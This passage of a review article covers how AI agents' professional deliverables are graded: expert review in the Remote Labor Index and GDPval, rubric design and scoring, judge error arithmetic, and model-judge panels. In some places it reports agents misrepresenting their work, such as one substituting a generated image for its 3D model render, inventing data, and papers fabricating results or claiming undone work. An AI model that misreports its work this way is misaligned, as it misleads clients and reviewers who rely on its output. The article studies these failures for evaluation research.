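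In preliminary tests, Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for individual projects, but these often didn't show whether an agent had completed the job. Especially in design, a deliverable could "technically satisfy rubric elements yet fail professional standards". The researchers therefore borrowed from how reviewers assess research papers and grant applications. They give no figures from the tests, so it's unclear how often the rubrics failed or whether better ones would have worked.

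### What the reviewers found wrong

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the written reasons from about 400 reviews into four kinds of failure. A deliverable could have more than one.

| Failure | Share of agents' deliverables | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A video of 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% | Empty files |
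| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

A program could catch the empty files and the short videos. It would have more trouble with poor quality, the most common failure, which included working web games with graphics below a professional standard. A reviewer has to look at several images together to notice that the house changes between them. These failures are a reason to judge the deliverable as a whole. They are weaker evidence that the reviewer must know the job, since anyone can see that a drawing looks childlike.

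Expertise probably matters more as agents make fewer crude mistakes. The best automation rate was 2.5% when the benchmark came out in 2025, and the Center for AI Safety had measured 15.8% by mid-2026. One of the newer deliverables, GPT-5.5's redesign of a bathroom, included an attractive picture of the finished room. The picture should have shown the agent's 3D model, but the agent had made it with an image generator. A reviewer had to open the 3D file to see that the model was misshapen and had no textures. The Center for AI Safety still relies on human reviewers, partly because an automated judge it built was too lenient with the newest AI models.

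### Comparisons by people in the same occupation

The Remote Labor Index uses a mix of trained workers and subject experts, who often have to learn about a job while reviewing it. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) matches reviewers to the work more closely. OpenAI recruited professionals averaging 14 years' experience to create tasks from their own work in 44 occupations. Other experts from the same occupations then graded deliverables for 220 of the tasks.

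Each expert receives the request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranks the deliverables and writes a detailed justification. In a version of *GDPval* for a 2026 conference, Patwardhan and colleagues specify that experts rank by how well each deliverable fulfils the request. A comparison takes over an hour on average. Each model produced three deliverables per task and three experts graded each one, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

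Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the models in the 2025 paper, with 47.6% of its deliverables rated as good as or better than the professional's. A 2026 poster on *GDPval* reports about 74% for the best newer model.

When experts preferred the professional's work, it was most often because the model had not fully followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok often failed to provide promised files, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude did especially well on formatting and slide layout. All the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated.

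These categories are fairly rough. Patwardhan and colleagues assigned each deliverable a single reason, although an expert may have had several. The 2025 paper also lists Claude among the models that lost mostly for not following instructions, whereas the conference version reports that Claude followed them better than Gemini and Grok.

The experts' reasons also show that they respond to form as well as substance. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a long prompt, mostly about checking the layout of its files, and experts then preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. A single verdict on the whole deliverable doesn't show how much the layout influenced it.

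Work that loses a comparison can still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's, and they found the work usable in roughly seven cases out of ten. About 48% of the ratings were "acceptable but subpar", and in another 23% the second expert thought the model's work was better than the professional's. About 26% were "bad", meaning unfit for use, and about 3% were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

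This exposes a weakness in the Remote Labor Index's scale, which combines whether the work is as good as the professional's with whether a reasonable client would accept it. Work that is somewhat worse but still acceptable doesn't clearly fit a score of 1 or 2. If such work is as common in the Index as among GPT-5's losses, and reviewers score it 1, the automation rate understates how much of the work a client could use.

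Patwardhan and colleagues also tested requests with less context. They cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the task and how to format the result. Experts rated GPT-5's work lower on these versions, and the model particularly struggled to work out the missing context. The test used an earlier set of tasks, so its win rates can't be compared with the main ones.

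The result fits the view that good work depends on more than the request itself. It also suggests that GDPval's main results overstate how well models would do at everyday work. Experts considered 89% of the 220 tasks well specified, whereas people at work often have to find out for themselves what a task is for.

### Eleven minutes for a week's work

Remote Labor Index reviews took 11.4 minutes on average, while the professionals had spent about 150 times as long on the projects. Reviewers had a soft limit of 20 minutes, which is too short to check every measurement in a set of building plans.

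Mazeika and colleagues reply that the agents' deliverables often had glaring errors. A reviewer can reject a deliverable after finding one serious flaw, but has to be confident that there are none before accepting it. Even the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of projects, so nearly all the reviews ended in rejection. Short reviews are therefore mainly a problem for acceptances, and Mazeika and colleagues rechecked all of those themselves. They could do this because there were so few. A success rate of 2.5% means 6 projects out of 240, but 15.8% means 38, and flaws in better work are likely to be harder to find.

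To look for false fails, two of the paper's authors reviewed one agent deliverable from each of 50 random projects and found none that reviewers had wrongly rejected. That result puts the false-fail rate at 5.8% or less, with 95% confidence. This limit is more than twice the best automation rate. If reviewers had wrongly rejected 5.8% of the deliverables, the best agent's true rate would have been about 8%. The two checks are therefore good evidence that the published rates were not too high, but much weaker evidence that they were not too low. Both checks were also run by the benchmark's own team, so they can show whether reviewing was careless but not whether real clients would dispute the standard.

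Mazeika and colleagues expect reviews to take longer and agreement between reviewers, which was 94.4%, to fall as agents improve. They suggest using more experienced reviewers.

GDPval's experts already spend far longer. They took 109 minutes on average to grade a task for the first time, over a quarter of the 404 minutes that a professional needed to do it. Reviews of that length use up much of the time that an agent saves. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the saving for someone who tries a model once, reviews the result and does the job personally if the result isn't good enough:

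expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per job and won 39.0% of its comparisons. Adding 109 minutes for review, and 404 minutes for a professional to redo the other 61% of jobs, brings the average to about 360 minutes per job. GPT-5 produced the work 90 times as fast as a professional, but the user saves only about 11% of the time. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of its comparisons, the process takes longer than doing the job unaided.

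The estimate is too pessimistic in assuming that the user redoes even work that is acceptable but weaker than a professional's. It is also too optimistic because it leaves out the cost of serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

### Recognising a model's work

Reviewers may be prejudiced for or against AI, which matters if they can tell which work a model made. In the Remote Labor Index they know, because they compare the agent's work directly with a professional's. GDPval removes model names from the files, but Patwardhan and colleagues warn that experts may still have recognised the style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The researchers didn't measure how often experts guessed correctly.

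Studies of other material suggest that people can recognise some AI-made work but not all of it. In *SLIDEFORGE* (2026), a paper on editing slides with AI, participants classed 77.4% of the slides from Anthropic's Claude Code as AI-made, compared with 23.6% of human originals. But they classed only 10.7% of the slides from the paper's own system that way, so they were probably recognising features typical of Claude Code.

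Text can be harder to identify as AI-written. The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes a study in which university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones, when guessing would give 50%. In another study, spine surgeons could not tell which application statements AI had written. GDPval's experts may therefore have recognised AI slide decks more easily than plain documents.

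Recognizing that work came from an AI matters only if it changes the reviewer's verdict. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes a test of this for literary writing, in which experimenters present AI text as human and human text as AI, then measure how much people's preferences change. Neither the Remote Labor Index nor GDPval reports such a test. GDPval's 74% shows that experts don't routinely reject model work, but a smaller bias in either direction could still affect the scores.

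### The reference deliverable and the missing client

A reviewer who has studied one good solution may mark down a different one that is just as good. For example, an architect who has just looked at one layout for a flat might see a different layout as a mistake. In the Remote Labor Index, the freelancer who made the reference deliverable also supplied the brief, so the brief may reflect choices the freelancer made while doing the work. Mazeika and colleagues kept its wording close to the client's original request where they could.

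Mazeika and colleagues also ask reviewers to judge how well the work satisfies the brief rather than how closely it resembles the reference. For some projects, a note tells reviewers to ignore extra features in the professional's version that the brief doesn't mention. These precautions seem sensible, but they don't report how verdicts change when reviewers work without a reference, so we don't know how much seeing one affects their judgment.

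A reference also has an advantage, because a reviewer who can see what a professional delivered is less likely to demand perfection. The maintainers in METR's study had no reference, which may be one reason they rejected so many human patches. GDPval keeps some of this benefit with less risk of anchoring, because its experts compare the professional's work with the model's without being told which is which.

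A harder problem is that a hired reviewer, unlike the client, knows only what the brief contains. Mazeika and colleagues can answer that real clients paid for most of the original projects, so the reference usually shows what one client would accept. But a reviewer can't ask that client what the work was for.

Both benchmarks also leave out much of the work where review by people who know the job would matter most. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require teamwork or contact with the client, and GDPval excludes tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge or communication between people. Their procedures have therefore worked on jobs that a stranger with a good brief can judge, and their results may not carry over to jobs that depend on knowing the client.

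### Recovering the context of a real request

In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) try to recover the missing context from usage records. With users' consent, they collected 20,000 coding-agent sessions from June and July 2026 and narrowed them down to 129 tasks. The requests were more varied than those in existing benchmarks. Bug fixing made up 13.8% of the coding requests that had a task label, but 67.4% of the tasks in three versions of SWE-bench.

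A usage record contains the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not a full copy of the user's files. Shi and colleagues use AI agents to rebuild the starting point in four steps:

1. They restore files whose contents appear in the record, undoing any changes made during the session.
2. They fill gaps by inferring the missing contents from the surrounding files, or by downloading public data.
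3. They work out which software the user already had and install it on a simulated computer.
4. They repeat the original agent's actions in order and compare each result with the recorded one. A mismatch points to a file or program that needs repair.

Human reviewers accepted 38 of the 46 file reconstructions they could assess (82.6%). Across 132 rebuilt environments, the average replay score was 0.9175, where 1 means every action gave the same result as in the original session. Some finished packages still lacked core files after a person had checked them.

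A high replay score means that the files and software behave as they did for the user, but the user's reason for wanting the work may still appear nowhere in the record. Shi and colleagues also discard requests that depend on unavailable private files, internal company systems or earlier conversations that they can't reconstruct. Their benchmark, like the other two, therefore leaves out many of the requests that depend most on private context.

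*Trace2Eval* also records why people preferred one piece of coding work to another. In 58.5% of cases they wrote about whether the software did what the user had asked, in 33.8% about whether it ran, and in 26.2% about how well it handled errors. They mentioned layout and ease of use in 13.8% of cases and the effort needed for repairs in 4.6%. Shi and colleagues turned these concerns into a rubric with 11 parts. People's reasons for their overall preferences can therefore supply much of a rubric, although a fault as specific as the prongs on the ring would have to fit under one of its general headings.

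## The case for written criteria

A vague question such as "Is this market report good?" is easier to answer when someone who knows the job first writes down what the report must do. For the van maker, the list might include an estimate of how many refrigerated vans Polish haulage firms will buy, a comparison of competitors' prices and a source for every figure. A junior colleague or a model can then check each item without knowing the business as well as the person who wrote the list.

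Grading with a rubric still depends on expert judgement, but the expert exercises it mostly once, when writing the rubric, rather than each time an agent submits work. Anyone who objects to a verdict can point to the rubric item they dispute. In *SoK*, a review of ways to grade written legal answers, Nagl (2026) argues that rubrics make grading easier to audit because people can separately check the standard, how a grader applied it and the final decision.

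Mazeika and colleagues rejected rubrics for the Remote Labor Index because work could meet the criteria and still be unprofessional. Better rubrics might have prevented some of these cases, so it matters how people write the criteria, how they turn marks into a verdict and how accurately graders check each item.

### Writing the criteria

*RubricCraft* (2026) gives a small example of what can go wrong. A user asks an agent to add a Total column to one sheet of a sales workbook and to leave the other sheets unchanged. A plausible rubric has three criteria:

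- the sheet has a new column labelled Total
- each total equals the sum of that row's monthly values
- the agent has not modified any other sheet.

An agent could type in the totals as fixed numbers or write formulas that update when the sales figures change. Both versions meet all three criteria, but the user would clearly prefer the formulas. Another agent might restyle a different sheet, and graders could disagree about whether that counts as modifying it. Applying the rubric to several different attempts exposes these gaps, which are hard to notice just by reading it.

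A rubric's author can revise the criteria against trial attempts and then freeze them before grading the work that counts. This is compatible with the common precaution of finishing a rubric before anyone sees the work to be graded. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) warns that a model that writes and applies a rubric in one step tends to fit the criteria to whatever the agent did.

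The wording of each criterion matters too. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of office work, comes with 20 principles for writing criteria. One is that each criterion should test a single thing, so that graders don't have to decide how to score work that meets half of it. Another is to ask for an explanation instead of an observation. "Mentions the age of Polish vans" would be a weak criterion for the market report, because an agent could meet it with one stray sentence. "Explains how the age of Polish vans affects demand" is harder to meet without useful analysis.

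Criteria also shouldn't overlap. If an agent uses the wrong exchange rate, it may get the revenue, the profit and the recommendation wrong, and lose points three times for one mistake. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* describes such cascading errors as a common failure. It gives a rough estimate that better rubric design alone produced about half of the improvement in its checker's kappa.

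Experts can also write down expectations that the client never stated. *LifeSearch* (2026) is a benchmark of research reports with about 20 criteria per task. Experts label each criterion as an explicit request or an implicit but reasonable requirement, as objective or subjective, and as essential or nice to have. Live formulas in the sales workbook would be an implicit requirement.

Professionals wrote the tasks for *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of questions about workbooks, and each task went through three rounds of review. They started from jobs that leading models had failed to do for them. This helps them find criteria that separate good answers from bad ones, but also makes the tasks harder than ordinary office work.

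### Turning marks into a score

Simple partial credit gives page numbers as much influence as the main finding. Weights can correct this. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FinProBench*, a benchmark of financial documents, give each criterion a weight of 1, 2, 3 or 5. They also subtract points for catastrophic failures:

score = (weights of the criteria met − penalties) / total weight of all positive criteria

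A short rubric for the van report might look like this.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Estimates how many vans buyers will purchase | 5 |
| Compares competitors' prices | 2 |
| Gives a source for every figure | 2 |
| Numbers the pages | 1 |

A report that lacks only the estimate meets three of the four criteria, but scores 5/10, or 50%. If it also contained an invented customer interview, a 3-point penalty would lower its score to 20%. The weights depend on what the client needs, so the rubric's author has to choose them by judgement.

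Rubrics can also be combined with automated checks. Niu, Zhao and colleagues' *DuMateBench* (2026) rebuilds 200 tasks from real users' sessions and uses programs to make 1,257 checks. About 93% of these test whether a file exists, contains the required content or has a valid format. A model judge then scores the content against a rubric, giving each criterion 0 to 4 points. The final score weights the programs' checks at 30% and the rubric at 70%.

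Niu and colleagues tested 20 combinations of agent software and model, and in every one the work scored higher on the automated checks than on the rubric. The best combination scored 91% on the checks and 83% on the rubric. This suggests that agents meet formal requirements more easily than they produce good content, although the two scales aren't strictly comparable.

All-pass grading doesn't need weights, because an answer must meet every criterion to pass. *GDP.pdf* (2026), a benchmark of questions about professional documents, ranks models this way and reports the average share of criteria met for more detailed analysis. In an example from Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, Gemini 3.5 Flash met 10 of 11 criteria on a question about a group of inherited disorders. It named the right disorder, cause and symptoms, but listed a related condition as a separate subtype. The answer scored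 90.9% for partial credit but failed under all-pass grading. The best model passes 33.4% of the time.

All-pass grading suits safety requirements especially well. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, includes safety criteria, such as whether the agent avoided a prohibited step. Few people would want good formatting to make up for failing a safety criterion. *ShellBench* also counts work as failing when the judge finds a criterion ambiguous, so an agent can fail because of a badly written criterion.

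Work can also meet every criterion and still be unacceptable, because a list written beforehand can't name every false statement an agent might make. On a benchmark of legal work, Artificial Analysis gives no credit to a deliverable that passes the whole rubric but contains a material hallucination (an important claim the model made up).

### How errors compound

All-pass grading is very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. Suppose a model judge wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that a deliverable meets. If its errors are independent, a deliverable that meets all 12 criteria in a rubric has a probability of 0.95¹², or about 54%, of passing. This probability falls quickly as the rubric gets longer.

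| Number of criteria | Perfect work passes if the judge wrongly fails 5% | Perfect work passes if the judge wrongly fails 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 12 | 54% | 89% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 43 | 11% | 65% |

LifeSearch averages about 20 criteria per task, and FinProBench has a median of 43. Both examples are realistic, although FinProBench avoids the problem by using weighted scores.

In practice, a judge's errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A judge that can't read one table may get several criteria wrong at once, then make no mistakes on the next deliverable. In the extreme case where all its errors fall on the same deliverables, perfect work would pass 95% of the time, however long the rubric is.

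By the same arithmetic, false passes are rare. If the judge also wrongly passes 10% of unmet criteria, a deliverable that fails one of 12 criteria has a 0.95¹¹ × 0.10, or about 6%, chance of passing. For one that fails two, the chance is 0.6%. All-pass grading therefore protects well against faults the rubric covers, but it rejects a lot of good work. Low scores are also hard to interpret, because with 11 criteria and a 5% false-fail rate, a model that gave only perfect answers would score about 57%.

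### How accurately models check single criteria

RuVerBench, a dataset Peng and colleagues published in June 2026, measures how accurate judges are on one criterion at a time. Each of its 2,458 items pairs an agent's output with a criterion; 1,615 concern research reports and 843 concern coding records. The researchers scored 18 models and the two groups of labellers by balanced accuracy against the final human labels.

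| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 94.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 89.4 (GPT-5.4) |
| Hired annotators | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Internal annotators | 93.6 | 86.2 |
| Average of the two human groups | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best models therefore did about as well as the average of the two human groups. But the hired annotators beat GPT-5.4 by more than five points on coding, and the internal group pulled the human average down by doing much worse. The comparison also favours people somewhat, because the final labels came from the same two groups, so any mistake they shared counted as correct.

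Even at 94.7% accuracy, errors add up across criteria. If Gemini were equally accurate on met and unmet criteria, and its errors were independent, it would pass a perfect research report on all 12 of its criteria 52% of the time. For GPT-5.4 judging coding records, the figure would be 26%.

Judges made two main kinds of error. They sometimes accepted partial evidence, such as a table row that lacked some of the required fields, and sometimes added requirements of their own. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected an answer that correctly described a software filter because the answer didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard. Judges were also better at checking format than logic. GPT-5.4 scored 95.1 when checking the format of research reports and 86.4 when checking their reasoning.

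A judge's accuracy also depends on what it can see. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) describes a checker that grades from the record of an agent's steps. The checker's error rates were highest for visual presentation (17.0%) and accounting logic (16.2%), which depend on the finished file.

Peng and colleagues also tested whether a judge can save time by checking several criteria at once. On research reports, no model lost more than 1.9 points with four criteria per request. On coding records, however, GLM-5.1 lost 23.0 points with four criteria per request and 35.4 with five. Checking criteria separately is safer, but the judge has to reread the same material each time. For an average coding record and 12 criteria, it reads about 593,000 tokens in total.

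Asking the judge the same question several times and taking the majority answer can reduce random errors. If a judge is right with probability p on each attempt, the majority of three attempts is right with this probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Taking the majority of three votes improves a judge that is right 80% of the time to 90%. But if a confusing criterion leaves the judge right only 40% of the time, three votes lower that to 35%.

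In the data, taking more votes sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Three votes improved accuracy on coding records by 0.4 to 3.3 points in the six models tested, and votes beyond five added little. GPT-OSS-120B was usually wrong on about a fifth of the coding criteria. On these, taking three votes instead of one reduced its share of correct verdicts from 10.5% to 6.5%. With nine votes, its overall score was 3.6 points lower than with one.

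All these results apply to criteria that people could settle from the evidence, because Peng and colleagues had first removed the subjective and uncheckable ones, such as one that required "the most up-to-date information" without fixing a date or source. They removed only about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable, but those criteria came from benchmarks whose writers were already trying to make them checkable. RuVerBench therefore shows that models are good at checking clear criteria, but not how well they would judge whether a report is persuasive or gives the van maker enough to make a decision.

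### Judging research that has no model answer

Rubrics could be especially useful where nobody has a correct answer to compare the work with. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 open research problems in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Ten scientists, most connected with US national laboratories, proposed the problems as follow-ups to their own papers. Nine AI agents attempted each problem, producing 135 papers with code and logs.

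The scientists first described each project and what a successful paper would have to establish. Claude Opus 5 turned their answers into a task description and rubrics, which the scientists then corrected line by line, making 112 edits. One edit required improvement on at least four of five test functions instead of the "vast majority." The draft also required only that an agent's repaired simulation work where the original had failed, and a scientist added that it must still work where the original had succeeded.

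The agents could read all the conditions in advance. Their papers had to meet three:

- **Integrity:** the paper contains no fabricated or untraceable results
- **Completeness:** the agent has supplied the required files and records
- **Sufficiency:** the research meets the scientist's standard for success.

GPT-6 Astra, acting as an agent judge, checked each item four times, and an item passed only if at least three of the four verdicts were positive. A paper had to pass every item under all three conditions.

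None of the 135 papers did, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and 68 reported work the agent hadn't done. GPT-6 Astra did best as an agent, with 11 of its 15 papers passing the integrity check, though it was also the judge.

The strict standard explains some of these failures. 128 papers lacked required files or records, such as training logs, which is a less serious fault than reporting a false result. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the items under each condition, 13 of GPT-6 Astra's papers passed for integrity, 8 for completeness and 4 for sufficiency. But six of the nine agents still had no paper that passed for integrity, and 83 papers missed the scientific targets. Judging errors alone probably don't explain results this poor.

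The repeated checks also show how a few items can decide a verdict. Across 52 papers, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same rating in all four runs for 94.9% of the items about the research itself, compared with 89.7% for GPT-6 Astra. But Claude's overall grade stayed the same for only 57.7% of papers, compared with 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Claude's few changes probably fell more often on items that decided whether a paper passed.

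### What the scientists saw that the rubric missed

Lee and colleagues then asked the scientists who wrote the original papers to read some of the follow-ups, without knowing which agent had written them. The researchers split the scientists' answers into separate points and looked for each one in the rubric. The counts below are calculated from the percentages the researchers report.

| Question | Points the scientists made | Points the rubric covered | Points on which the judge agreed |
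|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper meet its goal? | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Is it near the original paper in quality or impact? | 73 | 55 | 35 |

The rubric reproduced all 41 judgements about whether the papers had met their goals, even though the scientists had approved it before seeing the papers. This is good evidence that experts can say in advance what a project must achieve. The judge agreed with 78% of the points about weaknesses, but only 48% of those about quality and impact.

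These figures measure how many of the scientists' points the rubric caught, but not how often it found faults that the scientists would have dismissed. Since no paper passed, the 41 agreements can't show that the rubric would recognise a successful one.

One of the missed criticisms concerned a follow-up to SNAP, a method for predicting how atoms interact. SNAP uses hand-designed formulas to describe the atoms around a given atom, and the agent had to replace those formulas with a description learned from data. The agent's paper compared the new method with SNAP and several other approaches. The rubric covered whether published research supported the motivation for the method and how substantively the paper engaged with that research. The judge rated both as substantive, with high confidence.

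The scientist disagreed, calling the paper's statements about earlier work "summaries of that work and not how it motivated the present work". Both the judge and the scientist could see the comparisons. But an agent can accurately describe five earlier methods and then present a new one that would have been the same without them. To build on them, it would have to explain which weakness it was trying to fix, what other researchers had learned about that weakness, and why this led to the new design.

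A scientist had improved one of these rubric items beforehand by allowing motivation from physics, chemistry and mathematics as well as from work on similar methods, but had not anticipated this problem. A better version might require the agent to say which earlier result led to each main design choice. But an agent could make its choices for other reasons and add the explanations afterwards, and one trained on such a rubric might learn to do so routinely.

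Another scientist complained that the papers "do not tell a story" and don't guide the reader through the findings. This complaint is hard to turn into a yes-or-no item without reducing it to something trivial, such as whether each section has an introduction. Lee and colleagues suggest turning experts' criticisms into new criteria where possible, but leave judgements of scientific merit to the experts.

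### Learning unwritten standards from real documents

Professionals may follow standards that they would never think to write down, but these can be inferred from their finished work. Wang and colleagues collected 1,723 documents written by people in 57 occupations in China's financial industry. For each occupation, a model looked for features that appeared in at least 60% of the documents, such as a section on risk in a stockbroker's report, and turned them into criteria. The researchers estimate that reusing these criteria for every task in the occupation cuts the time needed to make a rubric from about four hours to 35 minutes.

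To test the method, Wang and colleagues extracted standards from other documents of the same types and counted how many the criteria covered. They did the same for rubrics of similar length that a model had written from the task request alone. In 30 occupations whose documents are common online, the criteria drawn from real documents covered 90.7% of the standards and the model's rubrics covered 89.2%. In 27 more specialised occupations, the figures were 99.1% and 78.0%. Real documents therefore seem to add most where a model has learned little about the usual conventions.

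But the test can't distinguish a convention from a standard of quality. A section on risk may help investors, or it may be boilerplate. The 60% rule could also exclude whatever makes the best reports unusual. Because models extracted the standards on both sides of the comparison, high coverage may mean only that documents of one type resemble each other.

The scores given to real professional documents raise a similar doubt. Human work averaged 73.7 out of 100 on rubrics drawn from other documents in the same occupation, while three AI agents averaged between 69.6 and 70.3. The differences are within the margin of error. The agents' work may have been almost as good, or the rubrics may have mostly measured conventions that agents copy well.

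Practitioners could help settle this, but none took part in the evaluation. The reported kappa of 0.76 measures how closely four model judges agreed with each other, not whether a banker or an actuary would agree with them. The judges also scored all the criteria in a rubric in one request, which may have lowered their accuracy.

### Good work that the rubric didn't foresee

Law examiners have long had to grade answers that reach a different conclusion from the model solution. In Germany, an examiner may not mark a legal argument as wrong if it is defensible and well reasoned. Examiners who use a rubric based on one solution can easily break this rule.

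Nagl gives an example in which question A decides whether question B arises. The rubric offers four points for A and six for B. A student argues convincingly that the answer to A is no, and therefore leaves out B. Marking the answer out of ten would limit the student to four points for a perfectly good solution, while marking it out of four would allow full marks for much less work. The examiner needs a separate marking path that gives the student a comparable chance to earn points.

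The same could happen to the van maker's report. An agent might find that Polish haulage firms plan to buy almost no vans, and sensibly leave out the staffing plan for the sales office. Under a rubric that requires a staffing plan, the agent would lose marks for giving the client the most useful answer. The rubric's author could require the plan only if there is enough demand, but would have to anticipate this possibility.

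Graders using rubrics can also give too much credit to work with a fatal flaw. Nagl describes a Polish study in which a model judge graded three AI-written legal judgments using the official criteria and the correct analysis. It gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, while the exam committee had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. Three judgments are a small sample, but the gap is large. Nagl recommends defining such errors in advance, although nobody has tested whether doing so would have caught the errors in these judgments.

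In another study, practising lawyers assessed answers to 30 legal tasks, written at three levels of quality. When the lawyers compared answers in pairs, their verdicts had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended order. When they used rubrics, the correlation was only 0.15. This counts heavily against those rubrics, but the test favoured overall comparison because the researchers had instructed a model to make all aspects of an answer better or worse together. Real answers are often strong on some issues and weak on others. The researchers also hadn't checked the rubrics against graded answers first.

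Other evidence in Nagl's review supports rubrics. In a German mock exam, the spread between graders' marks was 2.94 points with a marking scheme and 5.25 without one. When GPT-5 received a sample solution and a marking scheme, its agreement with human graders rose from 0.31 to 0.60 on criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 on public law, measured by a form of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. However, the same materials reduced GPT-5.1's agreement with the graders.

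Nagl concludes that rubrics should be the default for legal grading, with an examiner making the final decision when a grade counts. German courts treat a marking scheme as an aid that the examiner may depart from. Nagl also suggests reserving up to a tenth of a rubric's points for a sound solution that nobody foresaw, as long as the examiner explains the award in writing.

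## The case for letting models do the review

Even with a good rubric, somebody has to read and mark every deliverable. Supporters of model judges argue that a model only needs to be as good as the person it replaces. If it agrees with an expert as often as a second expert would, paying the second expert adds little accuracy, and the model can do the job for much less money.

The argument for letting models review agents' work comes from research on chatbots. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) asked people and GPT-4 which of two chatbot answers was better. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. A judge could usually read both answers in a minute or two, without opening any files.

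Reviewing an agent's work is harder because the deliverable may be a workbook with ten linked sheets, and its value may depend on source files the judge has never seen. Developers have tried to adapt model judges by giving them software for opening files, dividing the verdicts among models from several companies, and letting the judge itself act as an agent.

### A single judge with software for opening files

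GDPval's automated grader does the same job as the benchmark's human experts. It receives a request and two deliverables, one from a model and one from a professional, and decides which is better or whether they tie. Patwardhan and colleagues built the grader on GPT-5. It works in an isolated environment where it can run Python but can't reach the internet. It can open slides, spreadsheets, engineering drawings and audio files using dozens of software packages.

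To compare the grader with the experts, the researchers turn each verdict into a number: 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the professional's is better, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement on one deliverable is then:

agreement = 1 − |expert's verdict − grader's verdict|

A pair of verdicts scores 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are opposite, and 0.5 if only one is a tie. Agreement between the grader and an expert averaged 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between two experts.

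Both agreement rates are less impressive than they look, because guessing would score about 50% if models and professionals won equally often. On that assumption, the grader gets 31% of the way from guessing to perfect agreement, and a second expert gets 42%. Chance agreement is higher when one side usually loses, which probably helps explain why both rates were highest for the less capable models. But Patwardhan and colleagues also point out that these models' work is easier to tell apart from a professional's.

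The rates leave out 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader often couldn't mark them or was unlikely to mark them reliably. Some required internet access, for example to find and download music. Three software tasks needed programming languages other than Python. The grader also handles sounds other than speech poorly, and some documents look different on its system because it lacks the right fonts. Better tools could remove most of these limits.

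The grader also agreed less with experts on work from OpenAI's more capable models, possibly because of self-preference. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and don't consider the grader a full substitute.

### A panel that takes turns

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses the same 220 tasks but compares models only with one another. As of November 2026, Artificial Analysis ran each comparison in four steps:

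1. It takes two models' deliverables for the same task and labels them A and B at random.
2. Software converts the reference files and both deliverables into text and images.
3. The system picks one judge from a panel of three (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5), and that judge decides which deliverable better answers the request. Gemini handles every task that includes audio or video.
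4. The verdict goes into the calculation of Elo scores. After an initial round, the system mostly pairs models with similar scores, since a lopsided match reveals little.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes about AI, criticised GDPval-AA in 2026 for relying on a single model judge. The benchmark has since moved to the panel.

Artificial Analysis also applies the same method to longer assignments in *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, which has 91 tasks in four simulated projects. Each project lasts several weeks and comes with source material such as emails, spreadsheets and interview transcripts. The three judges from GDPval-AA compare the deliverables twice, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation. An older panel (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) grades the deliverables against a rubric. Artificial Analysis turns the rubric results into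 simulated matches between models, then combines these with the two sets of comparisons in one Elo score.

Each verdict from these panels comes from one judge, not a vote. If each judge is right 80% of the time, the panel's verdicts are too, whereas a majority vote can be more accurate. Using one judge costs about a third as much. This is a reasonable way to rank models, because random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but they don't cancel out when a client needs to know whether a single report is any good.

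Having three models take turns as judge dilutes the bias of any one of them. If Claude and another model write equally good reports, and the Claude judge picks Claude's report 65% of the time while the other two judges are impartial, Claude wins 55% of the comparisons. A majority vote would be worse here, at 57.5%, because the impartial judges would disagree half the time and leave the decision to the biased one. Neither method helps if all three judges have the same bias, such as a preference for longer reports.

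The same judge marks a given rubric criterion for every model, which makes the models' scores easier to compare. But if that judge misreads the criterion, it will probably misread it for every model.

### Allowing for mistaken judges

Elo scores usually come from the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each competitor a strength, s, and calculates the probability that A beats B from the difference between their strengths:

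p = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Artificial Analysis now uses an extension called Crowd-BT, which allows for judges who sometimes get the answer the wrong way round. Each judge has a quality, q, which is the probability that its verdict follows the underlying preference instead of reversing it:

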